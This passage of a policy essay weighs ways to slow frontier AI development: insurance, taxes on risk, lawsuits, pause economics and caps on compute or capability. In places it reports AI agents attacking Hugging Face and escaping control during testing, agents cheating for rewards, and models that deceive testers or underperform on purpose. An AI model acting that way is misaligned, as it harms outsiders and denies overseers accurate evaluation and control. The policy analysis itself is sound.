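Insurers also have limited capital. In 2025 all the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had less than $1 trillion combined. A law might therefore require only $10 billion of cover. If the chance of a disaster at least that large is 1% a year, a fair annual premium is about $100 million. If the disaster would cost $80 trillion, the expected annual harm is $800 billion, or 8,000 times the premium. The insurer has good reason to demand precautions that make a disaster less likely, but no reason to demand ones that only reduce the harm beyond the first $10 billion.

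Insurance against AI catastrophes would also be hard to price, because insurers have no record of past catastrophes to work from and one faulty model could harm customers all over the world at once. Car insurers can base their prices on millions of past accidents, which don't all happen on the same day. Several states, including California, also forbid insurance against punitive damages. A legislature that adopted both of Weil's proposals would need to change that rule or accept that the insurance wouldn't cover the most important damages.

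Developers could instead own the insurer together, as a mutual. It would understand the technology better than an outside insurer, and its members might show it things they would hide from a regulator. Members would also help pay for each other's accidents, so each would want to know what the others were doing. American nuclear operators own a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, that covers damage to their own plants.

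Sharing losses through a mutual insurer can also weaken caution. If three developers split all claims equally, one that causes $3 billion of damage pays only $1 billion. To keep members careful, the mutual would have to inspect them and charge the riskier ones more. Even then, a mutual of three developers worth $1.75 trillion each could pay at most $5.25 trillion, which is less than 7% of $80 trillion.

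A mutual could try to limit how fast its members advance by refusing to insure any that went too fast. If the law also made membership compulsory, this would come close to a common rule run by the industry. But the members would be competitors agreeing to slow down, which brings back the antitrust problem, and they could use expensive conditions to keep newcomers out.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States has had a scheme like this for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress extended in 2024 to run until 2065. The operator of a large nuclear plant must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge. With roughly 95 reactors, the insurance and the shared payments together come to about $16 billion.

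Operators owe nothing above that. Congress promised in the act to do whatever it considers necessary to compensate victims in full, but no company or agency has a fixed duty to pay. Victims would bear the remaining losses unless Congress voted to cover them with taxpayers' money.

The second layer is a useful model for AI because it gives every operator a stake in the safety of every other. It also guarantees victims some money without long arguments about who was at fault. But the cap limits deterrence just as bankruptcy does. Sixteen billion dollars is one five-thousandth of the harm in the pandemic example, and developers would have no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that amount.

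Weil rejects Price-Anderson as a model for AI because it caps liability. A cap makes sense, he argues, if the main purpose is to compensate victims, but for AI the main purpose should be to prevent the disaster. He adds that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, whereas nobody yet knows how to make an AI system safe at any level of ability. Nuclear operators also face strict federal safety rules, so Price-Anderson isn't an example of liability replacing regulation. Weil blames those rules for almost stifling the industry.

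### A tax on risk

Pigou's tax avoids some of these problems because the government collects it before any harm occurs, so it doesn't depend on anyone surviving to sue.

A tax can also change the incentives in a race because, unlike ruin, it falls only on the side that deploys. In the earlier example from Tan's model, going first was better by 35 than letting the rival go first, however bad ruin would be, because ruin would strike both sides. The expected harm to the rival was 100, so a tax of 100 would outweigh that advantage. Tan's players were states, which nobody can tax, but the same reasoning applies to companies under one government.

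The difficulty with a tax is setting the amount. A government can tax each tonne of carbon because a tonne does about the same harm wherever it comes from. Weil points out that nobody can measure as directly how much a given step by an AI company adds to the danger. A tax on computing power would be easy to calculate, but it would charge the same for a safe training run as for a dangerous one of equal size.

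Suppose officials try to tax the risk itself, at $1 million a life.

| Chance that a training run causes extinction | Tax on the run |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $8.2 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $82 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $820 billion |

A large developer might pay the first amount and carry on. The last amount would take nearly half the value of a $1.75 trillion company, so it would work as a ban. No existing test can show which row is right.

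Expert surveys don't settle the expected loss from a developer's next model. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a 21.5% estimate for catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, with a fairly narrow 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. But the estimate covers any harm above a threshold, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A 21.5% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $21.5 billion, while the same chance of extinction is one of about $1,800 trillion. The estimate is also for the whole world over five years, not for a single model.

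*Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), by the economist Martin Weitzman, explains when a direct limit is safer than a tax. Officials who set a tax don't know exactly how companies will respond, and if harm rises steeply with the amount of an activity, a mistake in the tax can be disastrous. A tax is better when harm rises gently and restraint is very costly. A limit on the speed of AI development therefore has the advantage if AI becomes much more dangerous beyond some level of capability. In a race for a very large prize, a developer might pay a surprisingly high tax and keep going. Uncertainty about the danger is not by itself a reason to prefer a limit, because whoever sets the limit has to guess at the danger too.

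### The lawsuits of November 2026

Two recent lawsuits in San Francisco Superior Court test what existing law can do. On 12 November, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The four nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

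They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- using AI systems to build better AI systems (recursive self-improvement)
- trying to build AI that equals or far exceeds human intelligence
- putting powerful systems into use when they could cause a catastrophe
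- putting systems into use that break into other people's computers
- putting systems into use that their makers may be unable to contain

The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the health or property of a whole community. They cite past incidents and possible future harm, and quote the companies' leaders on the danger, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports.

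To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, and California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. It is much less certain that a court would treat a possible future extinction as a present nuisance.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI four days later under the same law and the same nuisance theory. His case is narrower and has more evidence behind it. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta argues that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards,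 and that it admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has strengthened its safeguards since July and that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has found.

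*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state is also seeking repayment of money people lost and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, a very small sum for OpenAI. The penalty could be far larger if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled, but neither amount would be an estimate of the risk to the public.

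By early December no ruling had been reported in either case. Other states are asking for similar orders. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal. Eight more states sued in October and want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

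The most important demands in these cases are for court orders, not damages. If the nonprofits won, a judge would halt development, a stricter limit on speed than any Amodei has proposed. The order would bind only the five companies they sued, and the judge, without a regulator's staff or technical knowledge, would have to decide when development was safe enough to resume.

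## Does slowing development reduce the danger, and at what cost?

If a judge ordered AI companies to stop developing new models, as the nonprofits in San Francisco want, people would be safer only if something useful happened during the pause. The pause would also delay new medicines and any other benefits better AI might bring. Premise 5 is that the extra safety is worth more than the lost benefits.

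### Two kinds of danger

Gan's model divides the danger from AI into two parts. State risk comes from having a dangerous system in use and builds up over time. Transition risk, or step risk, arises each time developers train a more capable system. A pause in development stops transition risk for as long as the pause lasts, but state risk continues unless people also stop using the dangerous systems.

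As an invented example, suppose that today's systems carry a 1% risk of catastrophe a year, and that reaching the next level of capability takes a year at the present speed and adds a 4% risk of its own. In this example, going twice as fast lowers the risk from today's systems to about 0.5%, because people live with them for only half as long, but doubles the risk from the step to 8%, because there is less time for testing.

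| Speed | Time taken | State risk | Transition risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 6 months | 0.5% | 8% | 8.5% |
| Present | 1 year | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| Half | 2 years | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| A quarter | 4 years | 4% | 1% | 5% |

Half speed is safest here. Slowing further adds more state risk than it removes in transition risk.

### When faster progress is safer

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that people who want humanity to survive should usually welcome faster technological progress. They begin with state risk alone. If *δ*(*A*) is the yearly hazard at technology level *A*, the total risk is

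∫ *δ*(*A*) / (speed at *A*) d*A*.

Developing technology twice as fast through a dangerous stretch halves the time spent there, and so halves the risk from it. If technology stopped advancing for good at a level with any hazard, a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

Growth can also make people more careful, because as they get richer they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they give up more for safety. The hazard may therefore rise at first and later fall, in which case faster growth brings the safer period sooner. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard today is 0.1% a year and humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, and standing still for ten years would lower it by about 0.6 points.

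The effect of slowing down on transition risk is less clear. Suppose the hazard is proportional to speed raised to the power *ζ*. The time spent on a given advance is proportional to 1/speed, so the risk of that advance is proportional to speed^(*ζ* − 1).

- If *ζ* is below 1, going faster lowers the risk.
- If *ζ* is exactly 1, speed makes no difference, and slowing down only postpones the danger.
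- If *ζ* is above 1, going faster raises the risk. In the table above *ζ* is 2.

If governments respond to faster progress by taking more care, acceleration can lower the risk even for some values of *ζ* above 1. Nobody has measured *ζ* for AI.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) later revised the paper and concluded that the speed of progress with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business blog, quotes the new version and takes it to mean that slowing down is misguided. That doesn't follow, because the safest speed may be above zero and still be well below the present one, as it is in the table.

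The result for state risk also applies only if all technology, including protective technology, speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the result fails. The danger from technology grows as (1 + *t*)^*k*, where *t* is time, while protection improves on its own schedule and divides the danger by (1 + *t*)². If *k* is 0, so that technology doesn't become more dangerous, the chance of survival is 37%. If *k* is ½, it is 14%, and if *k* is 1 or more, it is zero. Advocates of pacing have a case like this in mind, in which capabilities advance faster than safety work.

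Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that governments regulate well. They write that slowing technology down would lower total risk only if policy failed badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of growth. An unregulated race between companies that ignore most of the harm could be such a failure. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not object to strict rules on how people use risky technology, since faster growth lowers risk in their model partly by bringing such rules sooner.

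### What has to happen during a delay

A delay helps if people use the time to learn things that make later systems safer. In Gan's model the hazard at any moment is

(state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−*S*),

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. That knowledge never goes out of date in the model, but some real safety work is less durable. A fix for one model's particular faults is useless once the developer replaces that model, whereas a better way to detect deception might protect people from many later ones.

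Gan set the rate at which researchers learn so that a 12-month pause would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The AI Futures Project had suggested 40% for a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The 40% figure is a judgment, so Gan's results aren't evidence that a pause would work that well.

The timing of a pause may matter as much as its length. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects moderate progress on safety until artificial general intelligence exists, because researchers can't yet study the system that matters. After that, he expects very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, fairly rapid progress for about a year, and then diminishing returns. He therefore favours moving quickly to artificial general intelligence and pausing briefly before full deployment.

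Amodei also thinks a pause is worth more once models are advanced enough to learn from, but he believes they already are. A practical drawback of Bostrom's later pause is that the leading developer would have to wait when it has the most to gain from deploying, and Bostrom notes that any lead is now only a few months.

### Computing power that builds up

Chip factories might keep running during a pause. When the pause ended, developers might use all the new computing power at once, and capabilities could jump instead of rising steadily. People would also have had less experience with intermediate systems. Bostrom lists this among many ways a pause could backfire, along with an extreme version in which the pause lasts until anyone can run a dangerous model on a home computer.

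By Gan's equations, progress would resume at roughly double speed after a 12-month pause, because compute would quadruple during the pause and four times the compute makes research twice as fast.

| 12-month pause | Time needed for the remaining progress | Delay to the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the 18-month period | 11 months instead of 18 | 5 months |
| Halfway to the final capability | 1.5 months instead of 3 | nearly 11 months |

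Faster progress after an early pause cancels more than half of the delay. A late pause preserves most of the delay, but developers then go through the most dangerous stretch in half the time.

The rush after the pause does no harm in Gan's model, because safety research continues during the pause and the danger of training depends on how far capability advances, not how fast (the case where *ζ* is 1). Faster progress also shortens the exposure to state risk. The objection matters if speed itself is dangerous, perhaps because testers need a certain number of weeks with each new model.

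A limit on speed can also avoid the jump if it never stops progress completely or is lifted in stages. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train better models, though they would still need a great many to serve customers. Neither point covers better algorithms, which researchers could keep developing privately and with little computing power during a pause.

### Growth against extinction

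Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction faster economic growth is worth. Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone for each year that people use it. They should stop using it when

*v* = *g* / *δ*,

where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly risk, and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States *v* is about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 a person. It rises as people get richer. With *g* at 10% and *δ* at 1%, they should stop when *v* reaches 10.

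How soon that happens depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| *γ* | Years of use | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is below 6, so people should not use the AI at all. When *γ* is 2, even infinite consumption would make life only a sixth better than an average American's today, so it would not justify a risk above one in seven.

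Jones finds that a large risk of extinction can be worth accepting if AI greatly reduces mortality. Extra years of life are the same kind of good as the years that extinction would take away, whereas a doubling of consumption may not be worth much to someone who is already rich.

The risk in this model depends on how long people use the AI, and therefore on how far growth goes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that how fast people reach the stopping point doesn't affect the risk. The model is therefore more useful for deciding where to stop than how fast to get there.

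Spending more on safety is an alternative to stopping. Jones considered it in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* (2025), starting from the United States' response to Covid-19. The figures in the first paper already suggest a large safety budget. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, or two and a half years' consumption.

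### Slower use

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be dangerous. Different sectors can adopt it at different times, and everyone learns about the danger as time passes. After a disaster, some sectors may be unable to go back to the old technology. According to a formula in their *Online Appendix* (2024), a sector should adopt only if the damage it could suffer is below

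*L* = *α* + (*ρ* − *g*ₙ) × [(*α* − 1/*R*) / *h* − 1 / (*R* × (*ρ* − *g*ₒ))].

Here *α* is the new technology's output per unit of quality, *R* is its quality relative to the old one, *ρ* is the discount rate, and *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are the growth rates of the new and old technologies. *h* is the yearly chance of a disaster that the sector can't reverse.

Suppose *α* is 1, the new technology is twice as good as the old, *ρ* is 5%, *g*ₒ is 1% and *h* is 0.5%. If the new technology improves by 2% a year, *L* is about 3.6, so a sector should adopt it unless the yearly damage could exceed 3.6 times its output. If it improves by 4% a year, *L* falls to about 1.9. Faster improvement is a reason for slower adoption because the potential damage grows with the technology's power, and a sector might be unable to stop using it. Each year without a disaster makes the technology look safer, which lowers *h*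 and allows more sectors to adopt it.

Acemoglu and Lensman's argument supports caution about where people use AI, but it does not directly support slower research. It also counts against a complete ban on use, since safer sectors could adopt AI first while everyone watches for problems. Companies that ignore the damage to others will adopt it too quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman find that applying the same rule to all sectors would help but would generally not be enough.

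### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Bostrom makes the strongest case against a long delay by considering only people who are alive now. Without superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, they have about 40 years left on average. If it went well, it might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at that death rate the average person would live another 1,400 years. If superintelligence kills everyone with probability *x*, launching it raises life expectancy whenever

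(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

That compares launching now with never launching. If people can wait for safer systems, the best delay in Bostrom's basic model is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

The risk of launching today is *p*, and safety research reduces it at the rate *r*. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*₀ (2.5%) and *m*₁ (0.07%). The formula gives these delays:

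| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

When safety research is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile. When it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

Bostrom's death rate is too high for short delays. A constant rate of 2.5% a year gives an average of 40 years left to live, but real death rates are low for the young and high for the old. By Bostrom's own count, about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the world's population. With that rate in the formula, the delay in the middle of the table is about 11 years instead of 8 months. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but on Bostrom's other assumptions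 the answer is still years, not months.

Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. But Olle Häggström, a 58-year-old mathematician, objects in *full speed ahead* that the race endangers his own chance of reaching 65.

### The break-even point

Suppose that AI would eventually prevent a fraction *f* of all deaths, and that a year's delay in development postpones this by a year. The delay then costs *f* × 62 million lives. If it also lowers the risk of extinction by *d*, it saves an expected *d* × 8.2 billion. The two are equal when

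*d* = *f* × 62 million / 8.2 billion = *f* × 0.76%.

If AI would prevent every death, a year's delay must reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points to break even. If it would prevent a tenth of deaths, 0.076 points, or about 1 in 1,300, is enough. The next table shows what share of the risk a year's delay would have to remove.

| Risk of extinction without the delay | If AI would prevent all deaths | If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths |
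|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | impossible | 15% |
| 1% | 76% | 7.6% |
| 5% | 15% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 3.8% | 0.4% |

Someone who puts the risk at 20% should accept a year's delay even if they expect it to help only a little. Someone who puts it at 0.5% should reject the delay if they think AI is about to end disease and ageing, but might accept it if they expect medical progress to be more ordinary.

The first column of results is close to an upper limit on what the delay must achieve, because no medicine will prevent every accident and murder, and doctors could go on using existing AI while developers held back the next generation. Counting years of life instead of deaths can lower the required cut further. If the people who died during the delay would each have gained ten years, and extinction would take 40 years from the average person, the break-even cut is 0.19 points even when *f* is 1. That adjustment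 disappears if AI would have made old people young again, because they would then lose as many years as anyone else.

The calculation leaves out benefits other than medicine that a delay would postpone, and harms other than extinction that it might prevent. It also leaves out the possibility that another country uses the delay to take the lead.

### Future generations

Extinction would also prevent the birth of everyone who might have lived later, while a year's delay does very little harm to people born centuries from now. If these future lives count, the 62 million deaths are small by comparison and the break-even cut in risk is smaller. Delay must still reduce the risk from AI somewhat, because it prolongs humanity's exposure to other threats, such as engineered pandemics, that advanced AI might have helped to remove. If those threats carry a 0.1% risk of extinction a year, a year's delay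 must cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to break even, however many future people there are.

The best length of delay changes much more. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's own figures gave a delay of 8 months. If the aim is only to make extinction as unlikely as possible, and the background risk is 0.1% a year, the same formula gives 29 years. Bostrom left this question for later work, and stressed in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that his paper doesn't settle which timing is best overall.

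Concern for future people supports a long delay much more clearly than a permanent ban. In Jones's model, the number of people and the weight given to the future both cancel out of the decision whether to give up AI permanently, because every later generation would share in the higher living standards as well as the risk.

The 29-year figure also holds only if researchers keep cutting the risk by a tenth every year throughout that time. If they ran out of ideas after five years, the risk would still be about 12%, and waiting the remaining 24 years would expose people to other dangers for longer without reducing that risk further.

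## Which government measures would slow the race, and which would only make it safer?

A law can slow AI development only by restricting something officials can check, such as the computing power used to develop a model or the model's score on a test. How much the law slows the race depends on what a developer still gains by hurrying. If every developer has to wait three months for a permit, one that was two months ahead is still two months ahead afterwards and gains as much from that lead as before.

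### Testing before release

Amodei proposed something close to a permit in June 2026, three months before he called for a slower pace. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that the United States should regulate frontier models the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Each model would go through technical testing, and the government could block or reverse its release if it proved too dangerous. Until then, Anthropic had mainly supported disclosure rules, because Amodei thought nobody knew enough about the dangers to write good tests into law.

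Anthropic (2026) published the details alongside the essay, in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The tests would look for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control of an AI system, and automated research that could make any of the other three worse. The process would work like this:

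1. The developer tests its own models, publishes a summary of the results, and reports on the overall risk at least every six months.
2. An independent evaluator sees the unredacted report and the developer's most capable models, and publishes its own opinion of the risk.
3. A government agency checks that the evaluator was qualified and had enough time and access, and looks at whether the assessments found a significant risk of catastrophe.
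4. If something is wrong, the agency can seek a fine or a ban on deploying further models. In extreme cases it can seek limits on a model already in use.

A government that can block a product can use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Amodei would therefore limit the power to the four dangers, and Anthropic lists further safeguards that lawmakers could adopt. A law could require the agency to win in court before any penalty takes effect, and to hold equally capable models to the same standard. It could also let the agency intervene only when an assessment has found a serious danger or a developer has broken the procedure, rather than on the agency's own opinion of the risk.

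The last of these safeguards would leave the most important judgment to evaluators hired by the developers. Anthropic recognises that companies might look for lenient evaluators, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases.

Testing can make rushing less worthwhile. Suppose that skipping some safety work lets a developer finish a month sooner but raises its chance of failing the test from 10% to 40%, and that failing delays it by five months. Skipping the work saves one month but adds an expected delay of a month and a half, so the developer is better off doing the work. But a developer that can pass the test still has as much reason as before to finish first.

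Training and internal use can also continue while a model awaits approval. A company that wants AI to automate its research gets much of the benefit before it releases anything. Internal tests can endanger outsiders too, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one. Anthropic's framework requires developers to report on risks from internal use, but its penalties restrict deployment, not training. The waiting period Amodei suggested in November goes further because it would delay using a new model to improve later ones.

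The tests are another weak point. Aviation inspectors have decades of crashes to learn from, whereas Anthropic admits that no mature system of independent AI evaluation exists. Amodei warns, from experience with Anthropic's voluntary policy, that a fixed list of requirements can direct 95% of a company's compliance effort to things that hardly matter and still miss some of the biggest risks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI's rival framework, also from June, describes the overriding of state laws far more fully than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors on which everything else depends.

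### A safety case and a cap on risk

Under Amodei's June proposal, a developer may proceed unless someone finds a problem. A stricter law would make the developer show that continuing is safe by presenting a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptably low. The government would decide how much risk is acceptable.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, includes rules of this kind in a larger agreement between the United States and China. It is a detailed story about how the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and it is meant as a recommendation, not a forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group doesn't expect anyone to prevent superintelligence altogether but thinks people can slow it down until the world is ready.

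Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, discussed the plan in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The two governments would forbid AI from rapidly taking over AI research. Data centres that train frontier models would publish their methods, while those that serve customers could keep their business private. Several companies in several countries would reach similar capabilities, and each side could destroy the other's newest computers if the deal collapsed.

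Publication would do a lot to end the race even without a speed limit, as it does in Gan's model. It would also let outside scientists check a company's safety case, which they can't do when the company keeps the evidence secret.

A cap on risk has to cover the whole industry over the whole period. Suppose the government allows any step with a risk of catastrophe up to 1%, and three developers each take ten steps at that limit. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one step causes a catastrophe is about 26%. To keep the total below 1%, the government would have to limit each step to a risk of about 1 in 3,000.

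Nobody can currently tell a risk of 1 in 3,000 from one of 1 in 100. A regulator that strictly enforced a cap on risk would therefore have to refuse nearly every request, which would amount to a pause until the science of estimating risk improved. But if the regulator were under pressure to approve requests, it would accept optimistic estimates, and the cap would slow development very little.

If the cap is credible, the first company to show that its next model is safe gets to build it before its competitors build theirs, so safety research becomes a way to win the race. But companies also have a reason to write a persuasive case that an unsafe system is safe, and they will usually know more about the system than the assessors do.

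*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A is only half of a deal, because it describes in detail how governments would see all use of computing power but does not set out a procedure for making decisions. This gap is serious because inspectors can agree on how many chips a data centre holds and still disagree about whether a model is deceiving its testers. The pace of development would depend on who settled that disagreement.

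### Limits on capability

OpenAI has proposed a limit that would depend less on judgments of risk. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on developers to agree on how capable their models may become, as measured partly by perplexity.

Perplexity shows how well a language model predicts text. Such a model learns to guess the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To measure its perplexity, researchers give it text that it has not seen and note the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. The average of −ln *p* is called the loss, and

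perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 10% would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity.

Small changes in a model's loss can accompany large changes in its ability. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that its models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability that models assigned to the right token rose from 37% to 47%.

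Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they understood what their models were doing and had better tools to monitor them. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Pachocki did not propose a figure for the first limit. Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. They also argued for limiting even a perfectly aligned system, because something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

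This is a proposal for companies, and neither essay names an outside verifier or a government overseer. A legislature could require every developer to stop at the limit and give a regulator the power to decide when to raise it.

Developers would still hurry towards a government limit on capability, but once several had reached it, none of them could gain a lead. Each would have a strong reason to invest in monitoring if it could go beyond the limit once its own monitoring was good enough. If the limit instead rose for everybody as soon as one developer had good enough monitoring, each would be tempted to wait for a rival to do the work.

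Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he thinks loss is a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it measures only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good answers, which can make it much more capable without changing its measured loss.

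Kaplan's figures show how far the two can diverge. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) puts some of these figures in a table. The last column is Anthropic's index of overall capability, where higher is better.

| OpenAI model | Loss after the first stage | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule forbidding models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on capability. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

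Kaplan also warns that developers could change their scores by adjusting how they train a model or format the test. A limit on loss would also push them towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be the more dangerous way to make a model more capable. Rewarding a model for results can teach it to get them by cheating, as OpenAI's agents tried to do in July.

No one can directly compare two companies' scores either, because each developer measures loss on its own private code. Only the trends are comparable. A public test would allow direct comparisons, but developers might train on it. A regulator could prevent this by keeping a test secret and running it on every company's models itself, though that would not help with reinforcement learning.

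Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. That is a better basis for a limit, because a developer would find it harder to improve its models without affecting any of the scores. But regulators would have more to argue about, and a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly on it.

### Limits on computing power

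Computing power is easier to check from outside than capability, because training a frontier model takes buildings full of chips and a lot of electricity. A regulator could cap the computing power used in a single training run, the total a developer uses, or the share it uses to make its models more capable. If a developer exceeded the cap, the regulator could fine it or have its machines switched off.

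A fixed cap on computing power becomes looser as algorithms improve. If researchers halve the computing power needed for a given result every year, then after two years a developer under the cap can do what would once have taken four times as much. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus would rather base a limit on perplexity than on compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from greater efficiency (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Under a cap, developers also couldn't buy a lead with more chips, so they would try harder to find better algorithms.

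Developers could try to hide a training run by spreading it over many ordinary computers. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that this would take perhaps 5% to 10% of the world's computers, too many for even the Chinese government to use secretly. If production of home computers were on course to double, the options under Plan A would include tradable limits on them or a redesign that made them useless for training AI.

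Plan A would restrict the growth of computing power because a large stock of chips could make a later takeoff much faster. A commentary on LessWrong, *plan a by ai 2040*, replies that a later takeoff would also begin with more knowledge of how to align AI, which would reduce the risk. The same uncertainty affects a pause, and it is a reason for governments to limit both the chips and their use if they can.

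A cap on the share of computing power used for capability research is closer to the common rule that Gan studied. Developers remain free to serve customers, and they gain nothing by moving computing power out of safety. But their total computing power keeps growing. If it doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, a developer that cuts its research share from 50% to 10% would be doing as much research as before within 14 months, so regulators would have to keep lowering the cap.

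They would also have to define capability research, and that definition would be the easiest part of the rule to evade. A developer could train a better model and label the work "customer service", or present work that makes models both safer and more useful as safety research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company divides its computing power, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. An inspector who could read the training records as well as the totals would be much more likely to catch a false label.

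### When fewer resources mean less care

A cap on a developer's total resources could make AI more dangerous when it arrives. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. A catastrophe harms every firm, whichever one causes it.

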